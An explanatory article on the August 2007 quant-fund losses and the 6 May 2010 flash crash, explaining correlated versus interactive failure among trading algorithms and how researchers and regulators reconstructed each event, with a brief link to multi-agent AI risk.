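# Homogeneous and heterogeneous trading algorithms in the crashes of August 2007 and May 2010

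## Two crashes and two ways a population of algorithms can fail

*Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law* (Kirilenko and Lo, 2013) defines algorithmic trading as the use of mathematical models, computers and networks to automate the buying and selling of securities. In about 2000, people still carried out most US share trades by hand, on exchange floors or at traders' desks. By 2010, automated systems executed nearly all of them, according to *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (Schapiro, 2010), a speech by Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The crashes of August 2007 and May 2010 help explain how algorithms trading in the same market can do harm together. *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the financial system* (Lo, 2016) concludes from both crashes that markets can break down while every system in them operates normally.

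The 2007 crash fell almost entirely on "quant" hedge funds, private investment funds whose computer models chose their shares. On Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, these funds lost heavily while the stock market as a whole barely moved. On Thursday the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell nearly 3%, and most of the funds lost again. Much of the damage reversed on Friday, though funds that had sold on the way down missed part of the rebound. The following week, the press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far at some of the most consistently profitable quant funds in the industry's history. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007), which used public data and had no access to any fund's records, tentatively proposes that at least one large investor had to sell a big portfolio quickly. The sale would have moved prices against every fund with similar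 holdings, leading those funds to sell too.

The 2010 crash hit the whole US stock market and lasted about half an hour. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern Time on 6 May, on an already volatile afternoon, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is an electronically traded futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. From 2:42 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a US share index, fell almost 600 points in about five minutes, to nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close, according to the SEC (2011). At 2:45:28 a circuit breaker, which halts trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast, paused the E-mini for five seconds. Its price then began to recover, but many individual shares went on falling. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, according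 to the official account quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Private investors were among the losers, because the fall triggered more than $2 billion of their automatic sell orders. Schapiro calculated that they lost over $200 million if each order sold at 10% below the closing price. ICI's *SEC Chairman* (2011) quotes her as saying that the fastest automated traders had a "very profitable day".

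### Correlated failure and interactive failure

A *correlated failure* happens when many members of a population fail at once because they hold the same positions or make the same error. Suppose a company sells a million alarm clocks with the same calendar fault, so none of them adjusts when daylight saving time begins and a million people oversleep. The clocks did not affect one another, and testing any one of them on the right date would have revealed the fault in all of them.

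An *interactive failure* is harm that arises when members of a population react to one another, though each works as designed. For example, if a room has a heater that switches on below 22°C and an air conditioner that switches on above 20°C, both run at 21°C and waste electricity undoing each other's work. An engineer who tested either machine alone would find nothing wrong with it.

The make-up of a population is separate from the way it fails. In a *homogeneous population* the algorithms or agents would make much the same decision in the same situation; in a *heterogeneous population* they follow different rules or goals. A reasonable first guess is that a homogeneous population is prone to correlated failure and a heterogeneous one to interactive failure, but similar members can also react to one another. *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a paper published by the UK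 government, describes how this happens. Some investors are forced to sell for reasons unrelated to anyone else's, but when a general fall in prices forces them to sell, many do so together, which lowers prices further and forces more selling. They all start selling because they are alike, and the losses then grow because they affect one another.

Some failures come from one firm's broken software and are neither correlated nor interactive. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital flooded the market with orders it had never meant to send, and lost $457.6 million. Lo recounts that the SEC traced the orders to old code, unused since 2003, that Knight had never fully deleted. Investigators have to rule out a malfunction of this kind before they can ask whether a failure was correlated or interactive.

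### How the markets in question work

In *short selling*, an investor borrows a share, sells it, and later buys it back to return to the lender, keeping the difference if the price has dropped. The investor is "short" the share, while an ordinary owner is "long". A *market-neutral portfolio* holds equal amounts long and short, so general market moves roughly cancel. If every share falls 3%, a fund with $100 million on each side loses $3 million on its long positions and gains $3 million on its short ones. It makes money only if the shares it bought do better than the shares it sold short.

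That protection fails when another fund liquidates the same portfolio. The departing fund sells the shares it owned, which lowers their prices, and buys back the shares it had shorted, which raises their prices. Every fund still holding the portfolio loses on both sides, even if the index does not move. Khandani and Lo argue that quant funds were likely to hold overlapping portfolios because similar methods applied to the same historical data lead to the same bets.

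*Leverage* is the size of an investor's positions divided by the investor's own capital. For a fund of this type, both long and short positions count. In an example from Khandani and Lo, a portfolio of $100 million long and $100 million short needed $100 million of capital under the ordinary US rule, a leverage of 2:1. A broker-dealer, which came under other rules, could in some conditions carry the same portfolio on $25 million, a leverage of 8:1. A $2 million loss on the portfolio would be 2% of capital at 2:1 and 8% at 8:1.

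The loss also raises leverage. With $200 million of positions backed by $23 million of capital, an investor who wants to return to 8:1 must close $16 million of positions, eight times the amount lost. Cutting positions to lower leverage is called *deleveraging*. Managers may choose to do this out of caution. A lender may also force it through a *margin call*, a demand for more cash or collateral after a portfolio loses value, because a fund that cannot meet the demand must sell positions.

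The harm such sales do depends on *liquidity*, which is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price far. The price move a trade causes is its *price impact*. Buyers want a discount on a large, hurried sale, partly because the seller may know something bad about the shares. If the seller turns out to have only needed cash, the price tends to recover at least partly. A sharp fall followed by a quick rebound therefore looks more like forced selling than bad news, and both crashes followed that pattern.

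Much everyday liquidity comes from *market makers*, traders who buy from sellers and sell to buyers all day while holding little inventory. They earn the small gap between their buying and selling prices. Standing ready all day is costly, so in one of the models that Kirilenko and colleagues discuss, market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden large excess of sell orders, and add more only after the price has fallen steeply. By 2010 much of this business had passed to *high-frequency traders*, very fast and active automated traders who, according to Schapiro, accounted for more than half of US share volume. Few had any serious duty to keep buying in bad times, and the E-mini market imposed none.

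A *futures contract* is an agreement to trade something at a set price on a later date. The E-mini settles in cash, and one contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500, or about $55 000 at the prices implied by the sale of 6 May. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect shares they already own, since a short position in E-minis gains when those shares fall. The big sale in 2010 was meant to provide such protection. Arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between related markets, keep the contract's price close to that of the underlying shares. When the E-mini becomes cheap relative to the shares, they buy E-minis and sell shares, so a fall in the futures market reaches the stock exchanges within moments.

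Electronic exchanges match buyers and sellers through an *order book*, a list of offers waiting at stated prices. A *limit order* sets the worst price its sender will accept, and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A *market order* has no price limit and trades at once against the best offers waiting. In the E-mini, orders at the best price are filled first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest is filled first. Suppose the only offers to buy a share are for 100 at $50, 100 at $49 and 100 at one cent. A market order to sell 300 shares gets $50 each for the first hundred, $49 each for the second and one cent each for the third. Something like this happened on 6 May, when the waiting offers for some shares briefly vanished and trades went through at a penny.

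A *stop-loss order* sells a share once its price falls to a level the investor has chosen. Many private investors use these orders to limit their losses, which works as long as prices move in small steps. If a share drops from $50 straight to $30, a stop-loss order set at $45 sells at around $30. The sale may then push the price down far enough to trigger the next investor's order.

### Finding out which failure a population is open to

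Anyone responsible for a population of trading algorithms or AI agents, or for the market they operate in, needs to know which of the two failures to expect. Past crashes help only if we diagnose them correctly, so diagnosing them is the first step.

1. Reconstruct what happened. The evidence may be thin, as in 2007, when outsiders had only public data, or rich, as in 2010, when regulators could see which account made each E-mini trade. Even then it took time: CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists preliminary findings on 18 May and full ones on 30 September. (The CFTC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates US futures markets.)
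2. Test rival causes. The official findings traced the 2010 crash to one large sale. In 2015, as Lo notes, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the same market on the same day.
3. Classify the failure, by asking whether the members would have failed had each been alone, and how much of the harm came from their reactions.
4. Calculate how it grows, whether with the number of members that share an error or with each round of reaction.
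5. Test the agents at hand. Likeness shows up when a tester gives each agent the same situation separately and compares the decisions. Interaction shows up only when the agents run together.
6. Choose safeguards to match. Buying clocks from several makers would have spared most of the million sleepers. It would do nothing for the heater and the air conditioner, which differ already.

The distinction matters for AI agents because both conditions are likely to hold at once. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few companies can afford to train a leading one. Such agents would share errors, biases and security holes. Overlapping training data could make even rival companies' models more alike. Meanwhile, agents from different developers, working for different people, will meet and adapt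 to one another, and Hammond and colleagues use the 2010 crash to illustrate the feedback loops that can follow. They object that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation. Such testing would miss a loop that needs two agents to run, though it can reveal an error that every copy shares if the tester happens on the right situation.

The same authors also describe a case that fits both kinds of failure. Agents with similar strategies may all sell in response to the same signal, and the resulting instability could be much worse if many agents that looked different from outside ran on only a few models.

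Each crash combined both kinds of failure. In 2007 similar portfolios exposed the funds to the same loss, but the funds then hurt one another by selling. In a second study, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) also point to a temporary withdrawal of market-making capital starting on 8 August. In 2010 algorithms with quite different purposes reacted to one another, but thousands of stop-loss orders all acted in the same way, and Schapiro pointed out that many market-making programs had much the same instruction to pull back after an abnormal price move.

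## Reconstructing August 2007 from public price data

Hedge funds and their lenders keep positions secret, so Khandani and Lo doubted that any outsider would ever see the records needed for a conclusive study of August 2007. But they did have the daily prices of several thousand US shares. They took a simple trading rule of the kind quant funds used, calculated what it would have earned each day since January 1995, and looked at the second week of August 2007. If the rule suddenly lost money, they might be able to infer from the pattern of losses what other traders had been doing.

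### A simple rule to stand in for the funds

The rule is a *contrarian* strategy from two academic papers of 1990. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. The position in share i on day t is

w(i,t) = −(1/N) × [R(i,t−1) − Rm(t−1)]

where N is the number of shares, R(i,t−1) is the return of share i on the previous day, and Rm(t−1) is the average return of all N shares on that day. Suppose there are three shares, and yesterday they returned +3%, 0% and −3%. The average is zero, so the rule shorts the first share, ignores the second and buys the third in the same amount as the short. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, which means that the long and short sides always match. If the first share then falls 0.5% today and the third rises 0.5%, the strategy makes 1% on its capital at the ordinary leverage of 2:1.

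A trader who follows this rule makes money when yesterday's price moves partly reverse. Sometimes they reverse because investors overreacted. Often, a share fell because someone was in a hurry to sell, and the buyer earns a reward for supplying liquidity when the price recovers. Market makers earn money the same way but trade faster, and by 2007 hedge funds were competing with the exchanges' official dealers for this business.

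The same trader loses when the hurried seller has more to sell. Suppose a large fund needs three days to sell a portfolio. Its sales push certain shares down on Tuesday, so the contrarian buys them, and on Wednesday the fund sells more. The fund is also buying back shares it had shorted, which pushes their prices up, so the contrarian shorts them. The contrarian loses on both its long and short positions until the fund is done. Prices then reverse, and the contrarian recovers much of the loss. Bad news that investors absorb slowly would cause the same losses without the reversal.

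The simulation excludes trading costs, so nobody could have earned its returns, which averaged 1.38% a day in 1995, or 345% a year. This matters little here because Khandani and Lo compared the rule's returns only with those it made at other times.

### Four days in August

On Tuesday 7 August the simulated strategy lost 1.16%. It lost 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday.

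The strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52% in 2006, which implies 0.52% × √3, or about 0.90%, over three independent days. The three losses add up to 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations. If returns followed a bell curve, a loss this large would not be expected even once in the lifetime of the universe. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

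Khandani and Lo rejected that defence. When an event that improbable under a model happens, it is sensible to conclude that the model is wrong. Either large losses were always more likely than a bell curve implies, or the spread of returns had suddenly widened. The strategy's popularity also created a risk that past prices did not show. Funds had measured their risk over years in which nobody quickly sold a large portfolio of this kind, so their estimates could not account for such a sale.

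Several details fit a large sale better than they fit news. The S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so the shares being sold were probably not an ordinary portfolio. Friday's rebound also suggests a large sale. The losses were worst among mid-sized companies. When Khandani and Lo sorted shares into ten groups by company size, the third, fourth, fifth and eighth groups lost between 8% and 9.4% over the three days. Those are roughly the shares a big quant fund would favour, since the largest companies offered this strategy too little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk.

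### What leverage did to the losses

A loss of 6.85% at 2:1 leverage would not ruin a fund, but few funds ran such a strategy with so little leverage. Khandani and Lo could not observe the funds' leverage, so they inferred it from the decline in the strategy's average daily return, which fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006 as more money went into pursuing the same profits. To match the 1998 return in 2006, a manager would have needed leverage of almost 8:1. In their second study, Khandani and Lo describe ratios from 4:1 to 10:1 as quite common.

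At 8:1 leverage, each daily return is four times the return at 2:1. The table starts with $100 million of capital, which supports $400 million of long positions and $400 million of short positions. The capital figures come from compounding the simulated returns in three ways.

| | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 | Capital if positions stay the same size ($m) | Capital if leverage stays at 8:1 ($m) | Capital if leverage drops to 4:1 before Friday ($m) |
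|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | 84.0 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | 72.6 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | 96.3 | 92.6 | 83.8 |

A manager who did nothing finished about 4% down, but by Thursday night had $800 million of positions on $72.6 million of capital. Few lenders would have allowed that leverage of 11:1. A manager who held leverage at 8:1 had to close about $200 million of positions and finished about 7% down. One who also halved leverage on Thursday night, after losing 25% in three days, gained only half as much from the rebound and finished about 16% down.

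The funds that acted prudently therefore lost the most. Khandani and Lo note that many long-term investors made money over August as a whole.

### Looking for the sellers in factor portfolios

The contrarian rule represents fast traders. Many quant funds traded more slowly and chose shares by *factors*, measurable characteristics that had been associated with high returns. In their second study, Khandani and Lo built portfolios from five well-known factors. Three measure how cheap a share is by comparing its price with the company's book value, earnings or cash flow. The other two are price momentum, which is high for shares that have recently done well, and earnings momentum, which is high for companies whose earnings have grown unusually fast.

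For each factor they ranked the shares in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles. The portfolio bought the top decile and shorted the bottom one. If a fund was dumping a portfolio like this, shares in the extreme deciles should have traded more heavily than usual, and the rankings should have predicted which shares rose and fell that day. To check, they ran two regressions for every trading day from January to November 2007:

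return(i,t) = α(t) + Σ β(f,t) × D(i,f) + error

turnover(i,t) = γ(t) + Σ δ(f,t) × |D(i,f) − 5.5| + error

D(i,f) is the decile, from 1 to 10, of share i on factor f, and each sum runs over the five factors. Turnover is the number of shares traded divided by the number in existence. The second equation uses the distance from the middle, 5.5, because a fund closing its positions sells shares in decile 10 and buys back shares in decile 1, and both add to turnover.

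R² is the proportion of the differences between shares on a given day that the five rankings account for. For turnover, it began to climb in late July and passed 10% in early August. For returns, it reached 13.9% on 8 August, its highest of the year. The rankings still left about nine-tenths of the variation in turnover unexplained, but the R² for turnover had never reached 5% before July, and it stayed above 5% in the last three months of the sample.

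High explanatory power alone does not prove that funds were selling. A credit crisis is especially bad news for cheap, financially weak companies, so investors without a quant model might also have traded them heavily in those weeks. Khandani and Lo acknowledge that a slow decline in a factor portfolio can reflect changing valuations. The portfolios' movements in the second week of August are harder to explain that way. The cheap-share portfolios had been slipping since July while the momentum portfolios rose. Then on 8 and 9 August the momentum portfolios fell sharply too, and on the 10th all five rebounded, erasing nearly all the losses of the previous four days.

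### Timing the sales

Daily closing prices don't show price moves that reverse before the market closes. The second study therefore used a record of every trade in S&P 1500 shares from July to September 2007, about 805 million trades, to compute returns over five-minute intervals. Khandani and Lo also ran a faster version of the contrarian rule. Every five minutes, it bought the tenth of shares that had done worst in the previous five minutes and shorted the tenth that had done best, much as a market maker would.

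The price data suggest two bursts of selling before the losses of 7 August. The first ran from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on Wednesday 1 August. Shares that were cheap relative to book value or earnings fell relative to other shares, while portfolios built on the other three factors gained slightly. The second ran from the market open on Monday 6 August until about 1 p.m. and was concentrated in financial companies. The portfolios being sold were probably long shares with high book value relative to price and short shares with strong earnings momentum. That Monday was the first day in the sample on which the fast contrarian rule lost money across all shares.

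The slower rule in the first study had made about 0.5% on the same day. Daily data could miss the trouble: shares of Radian Group, a financial company, for example, opened at $23.27, traded as low as $17.44 and closed at $23.23.

Radian also headed Khandani and Lo's list of the shares most affected that morning. They counted the five-minute periods in which each share lost money under the contrarian rule. They estimated that a share would do so by chance in seven or eight of the day's 76 periods, and Radian did so in 35. But their benchmark assumes that every share is equally likely to be among the best or worst tenth, and a very volatile share is there much more often. A share that was there all day would lose money in 38 periods by chance alone. The list may therefore partly reflect volatility, and in a mortgage crisis the volatile shares would be financial companies anyway.

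The start and end times are also somewhat uncertain, because Khandani and Lo read them off charts by eye. Somebody probably traded factor portfolios heavily on those two mornings, but it is less certain which factors the seller was long and which short. Khandani and Lo infer that the portfolios sold on 1 August were long shares with high earnings relative to price, while those sold on 6 August were short them.

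### Did market makers pull back?

The fast contrarian rule imitates market making, so its losses give some idea of how real market makers fared. Its average return per five-minute trade was +4.28 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on Friday 3 August. On Monday and Tuesday it was slightly negative, at −1.30 and −1.12. On Wednesday 8 August it dropped to −18.69, and holding each position for an hour instead lost 62.49 basis points on average. Returns stayed negative until the following Tuesday.

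A trader who could hold positions for five days profited from the same disorder. Buying Wednesday's losers and shorting Wednesday's winners earned 8.20% over that period without extra leverage, and the same strategy starting from Thursday's prices earned 8.96%.

Khandani and Lo explain the difference with a model in which two forces move share prices. Hurried trades cause temporary disturbances that fade, and a common factor moves many shares together and may carry on in the same direction. In a simplified case, the contrarian's expected profit from holding positions for q periods is proportional to

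(1 − θ^q)/2 − V × ρ(1 − ρ^q)/(1 − ρ)

Here θ is the fraction of a temporary disturbance that remains after one period, ρ measures how far the common factor's moves persist from one period to the next, and V measures how large and uneven the common moves are compared with the temporary ones. The first term is the reward for supplying liquidity, and the second is the loss from trading against a trend. With θ at 0.5, V at 3.125 and ρ at 0.1, the result for one period is 0.25 − 0.31, a small loss. For five periods it is 0.48 − 0.35, a gain, because the trend soon stops adding to the loss while the reward keeps growing for longer. They chose the values of θ and V arbitrarily, so the formula explains the pattern but doesn't measure anything about 2007.

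A long sale could produce all this even if every market maker kept trading, but Khandani and Lo give two reasons to think some stopped on 8 August. First, trading in factor portfolios had been heavy all week and, except in price-momentum shares, was not much heavier on the 8th and 9th, yet losses suddenly spread to every group of shares they examined. If selling had not changed much, market makers may have become less willing to buy. The second reason is price impact, which they estimated for each share by regressing its returns on the logarithm of the dollar value traded, with a positive sign for purchases and a negative sign for sales. Price impact had already risen a great deal in July. They estimated that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. Price impact jumped again on 10 August and stayed high for another week.

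They suspect that the market makers who withdrew were high-frequency hedge funds, which had no duty to keep trading and had just lost money on Monday and Tuesday. This is the most speculative part of the reconstruction, because no record identifies a trader who left. Trading in price-momentum shares jumped on the 8th, so heavier selling may account for some of the damage. The second rise in price impact also came two days after the supposed withdrawal. If market makers did pull back, though, they were reacting to other traders, which counts against blaming the 2007 crash on similar algorithms alone.

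### The unwind hypothesis

Together the two studies suggest the following sequence, which Khandani and Lo call the Unwind Hypothesis.

1. In July, problems with US mortgages caused heavy losses at hedge funds and bank trading desks. Some of these ran many strategies at once, including quant share portfolios. Firms take several business days after the end of a month to value everything they own, so early August may have been when managers first saw the full damage.
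2. At least one of them decided, or had to, raise cash or cut risk. It sold its quant share portfolio because shares were the easiest thing to sell. The sales began in July, picked up on 1 August and became much heavier on the 6th.
3. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and on 7 and 8 August those funds made large losses.
4. Many of them then deleveraged, which deepened the losses. At about the same time some market makers may have stepped back.
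5. On 9 August the selling spread to other kinds of share fund and may have contributed to that day's fall in the S&P 500. The *Wall Street Journal* also blamed the mortgage market and the French bank BNP Paribas, which had stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds.
6. By Thursday's close the sellers had finished, or new investors had noticed the bargains, or both, and on Friday prices rebounded.

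The losses that funds reported, which Khandani and Lo collected from the *Wall Street Journal*, were roughly the size of the simulated strategy's losses. With 8:1 leverage, the simulated strategy had lost about 15% in two days by the evening of 8 August. By that date, Highbridge Capital Management's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18% for the month, and another Highbridge fund was down 5.2%. Renaissance Technologies told investors that a key fund had lost 8.7% so far in August. Tykhe Capital's largest fund lost about 20%, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week.

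On this account, the quality of the funds' models hardly matters, because losses can spread between any funds that hold the same positions. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and shorts every share with an even one. Although the strategy is meaningless, if several large funds follow it and one of them liquidates, the others lose money, and they lose more when the sale is bigger and faster.

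There are good reasons to think that quant funds held similar positions. By early 2007 the two relevant categories in a hedge-fund database held more than $160 billion, and the average fund had grown from $62 million in 1994 to $229 million. Many managers also used risk software from the same few suppliers, which tended to make their portfolios alike.

In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt, and hedge funds that traded bonds, most famously Long-Term Capital Management, had to sell in a hurry. The same simulated share strategy showed no sign of trouble then. Khandani and Lo offer three explanations, all of which may be partly true: in 1998 fewer firms ran both bond and share strategies, less money followed the share strategies, and the funds used less leverage. The last two would mean that the strategy was not yet crowded. But 1998 is only one comparison, and much else about the stock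 market changed by 2007.

### Later checks and remaining doubts

Khandani and Lo report that others also blamed crowding. Matthew Rothman, an analyst at Lehman Brothers, attributed the losses to funds cutting similar positions. His note was first released on 9 August, while the losses were still continuing. Goldman Sachs Asset Management reached much the same conclusion and found evidence of similar selling in Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe, which makes an explanation specific to US shares less likely. Goldman also ran one of the worst-hit funds, so it had some interest in an explanation that did not blame its models.

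Cont and Wagalath (2012), in *Fire sales forensics*, took a different route to the same event. Their method relies on the way a forced sale changes how shares move together. When a fund sells two shares at once, both fall, even if the companies have nothing to do with each other. When it sells one and buys back another that it had shorted, they move in opposite directions. The pattern of these extra co-movements should therefore make it possible to work out what was sold. In their model

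C = Σ + LMΠΣ + ΣΠML

where Σ is the covariance matrix of returns in normal times, a table of how each pair of shares moves together, and C is the same table during the suspected sale. L contains a measure of how easily trades move each share's price, and Π contains average prices. M describes what was sold and how intensively. Everything except M can be estimated from public data, so they solve the equation for M. They can then test whether M differs from zero by more than chance would allow.

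They applied this to 487 shares in the S&P 500, treating the year to 3 August 2007 as normal and 6 to 9 August as the period of the suspected sale. The portfolio they recovered was long 250 of the shares and short 237, with $15 of long positions and $14 of short ones for every dollar of capital. Capital here seems to mean the long side minus the short side, so the ratio reflects how closely the two sides balanced more than how much anyone had borrowed. The portfolio's positions were almost unrelated to those of an index fund, which would explain why index funds came through the first days unharmed. The calculation holds the price impact of trades fixed, so in this model a large sale can account for what happened even if no market makers withdrew, although that does not show that none did.

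This is useful support because the method does not start from any guess about the funds' trading rules, but it is weaker than the detail of the result suggests. Cont and Wagalath report that their test rejects chance for two sets of data from the crisis of autumn 2008, but they report no such result for August 2007. They had at most four daily returns per share from which to estimate a table of how 487 shares moved together, which has more than 118,000 distinct entries. The period they treat as normal also includes July and 1 August, when Khandani and Lo think the selling had already begun. The model also attributes any unusual co-movement to forced sales, so it cannot detect another cause.

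Khandani and Lo call their own hypotheses "speculative, tentative, and based solely on indirect evidence". In 2007 they thought that people inside the industry already knew what had happened. A year later they thought that even the funds involved might not have understood what was happening around them.

These studies don't identify the first seller, and neither method could. The contrarian rule detects pressure on prices regardless of who causes it, and Cont and Wagalath's matrix adds all the sellers together. The crisis may therefore have begun without any fund being forced to liquidate, a possibility Khandani and Lo take seriously. Several quant managers, worried by the news from the mortgage market, may each have decided at the start of August to cut leverage a little, without realising how many others held the same shares. In that case, even the first sales came from similar funds making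 the same decision at the same time.

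## Reconstructing 6 May 2010 from account records

Researchers had to infer the sellers of August 2007 from prices, but officials could look up those of 6 May 2010 in trade records. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, gives the CFTC a record of every trade, including the buyer's and seller's accounts. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC used these records in a joint report published on 30 September 2010, and Kirilenko and colleagues used them in their paper. The report and the paper are not independent, because the report's description of E-mini trading relied partly on an early version of the paper, and Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

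Twelve days after the crash, the CFTC and SEC reported in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that they had no evidence that a mistyped order, computer hacking or terrorism had set it off, though they could not completely rule these out.

### The fall in the E-mini

By 2:30 p.m. Eastern Time, the Dow was down about 2.5% on worries about European government debt, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the staff report. Orders waiting to buy E-minis had already shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion.

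At 2:32 the mutual fund company, which the press widely identified as Waddell & Reed, started its program to sell 75,000 contracts. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Over the previous three days, volume had averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours. It finished in about 19 minutes because volume soared.

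Only two trades in the previous 12 months had changed a trader's E-mini position by as much or more in a day, and one of them was by the same fund company. That time, the company combined manual and automated selling and took about five hours. This suggests that the speed of the 6 May sale did more harm than its size, but traders were also much more nervous that day.

At first, the program sold to high-frequency traders, other intermediaries, investors who wanted to own the contracts, and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either individual shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the S&P 500. An ETF is an investment fund whose shares trade on an exchange, so selling SPY is another way to sell the whole index.

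The high-frequency traders built up a combined position of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, in competition with the program. Over the same period they bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts, more than a third of the market's volume. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. In those three minutes the E-mini fell about 3%, and the arbitrageurs' selling pushed SPY down by about the same amount.

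The price then fell most steeply, dropping another 1.7% in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27. High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in that time, about 49% of the total, but as a group they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The staff report called this a "hot potato" effect because they were quickly passing the same contracts back and forth. The figures imply that the whole market traded about 55,000 contracts in those 14 seconds, nearly 40 times the average rate of the three previous days.

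By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost 5% in four and a half minutes, and SPY had lost 6%. The orders still waiting to buy E-minis were worth $58 million and totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number waiting that morning. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts and had 40,000 left to sell.

### Five seconds without trading

At that moment the E-mini's circuit breaker, which CME calls Stop Logic, halted trading. Stop Logic is designed to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders. It halts trading when the latest price would trigger a series of these orders and the resulting trades would move the price outside a fixed range. For the E-mini, the range was 6 index points in either direction, about half a percent of the index.

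During the halt, traders could send, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then used the waiting orders to set a starting price, in an auction like the one that opens each trading day. Ordinary trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes, according to the 2014 version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper.

The program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold roughly 2,600 contracts a minute before the halt and must have sold about 7,000 a minute after it to get through the remaining 40,000, yet prices rose. The speed of the sale therefore cannot explain the fall by itself. The number of buyers willing to hold the contracts also mattered, and it was much higher after 2:45:33.

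The halt probably helped to bring buyers back. The staff report concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess and algorithms time to reset. But the E-mini was also 5% cheaper than it had been a few minutes earlier, which might have attracted buyers anyway, and one episode isn't enough to separate the two explanations. It would be useful to compare the halt with those of autumn 2008, when Stop Logic halted the E-mini several times in market conditions that, according to the CFTC and SEC, looked similar.

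### The second collapse, in individual shares and funds

While the E-mini recovered, many shares and ETFs lost almost all their buyers. The plunge in the index triggered automatic pauses in many firms' trading systems, and people at those firms then had to decide whether to restart the systems. They told investigators that they worried about whether the prices they saw were errors, how large their losses and positions had become, and whether their systems could handle the volume. They also worried that exchanges might later cancel some of their trades, leaving them with only one side of a balanced position. Several feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

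Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, some offered to trade less, and others stopped bidding. A few went back to trading by hand, which they could do for only a handful of stocks. Meanwhile more sell orders arrived. Dealers who normally filled many private investors' orders themselves now sent them to the exchanges.

When the real bids in a share ran out, sell orders traded against *stub quotes*. These came from market makers who had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times. When they did not want to trade, they quoted absurd prices, such as one cent to buy or $100,000 to sell. Orders that reached these quotes on 6 May account for many of the more than 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40.

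These trades were a small share of the total. FOW reported that investors traded about 2 billion shares, worth $56 billion, between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of them at prices within 10% of their 2:40 level. About 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price, but ETFs made up about 70% of the US-listed securities that fell 60% or more.

The exchanges' rules may have made matters worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved too sharply, to let more buyers arrive. But the share, unlike the E-mini, also traded on other exchanges, where impatient sellers might find even fewer buyers. Some market participants thought this deepened the falls, while others thought the slowdown had gathered buyers who absorbed some of the selling. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, where almost all ETFs had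 their main listing. They could do this when another exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond. In May 2010 the CFTC and SEC considered both effects possible but still in need of investigation.

### Sorting 15,000 accounts by what they did

E-mini traders have no official labels, so to study how different kinds of trader behaved, Kirilenko and colleagues grouped more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and what position they held. They used the records for 3 to 6 May, which give the time of each trade to the second and the order of trades within each second. The records also mark which side had an order waiting and which side traded against it.

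They first looked for intermediaries, accounts that buy and sell all day and hold little. To qualify, an account had to meet three conditions over the three days before the crash:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on at least one of the days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of the number of contracts it traded that day.
- Its position during the day stayed close to its position at the end of the day.

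For the last condition they calculated, for each day,

√[ (1/405) × Σ ( (NP(t) − NP(405)) / Vol )² ]

and required the three-day average to be 0.5% or less. NP(t) is the account's net position at the end of minute t, the trading session has 405 minutes, and Vol is the number of contracts the account traded that day. An account that trades 10,000 contracts a day could end the day up to about 500 contracts long or short, but its position could typically stray only about 50 contracts from that level during the day.

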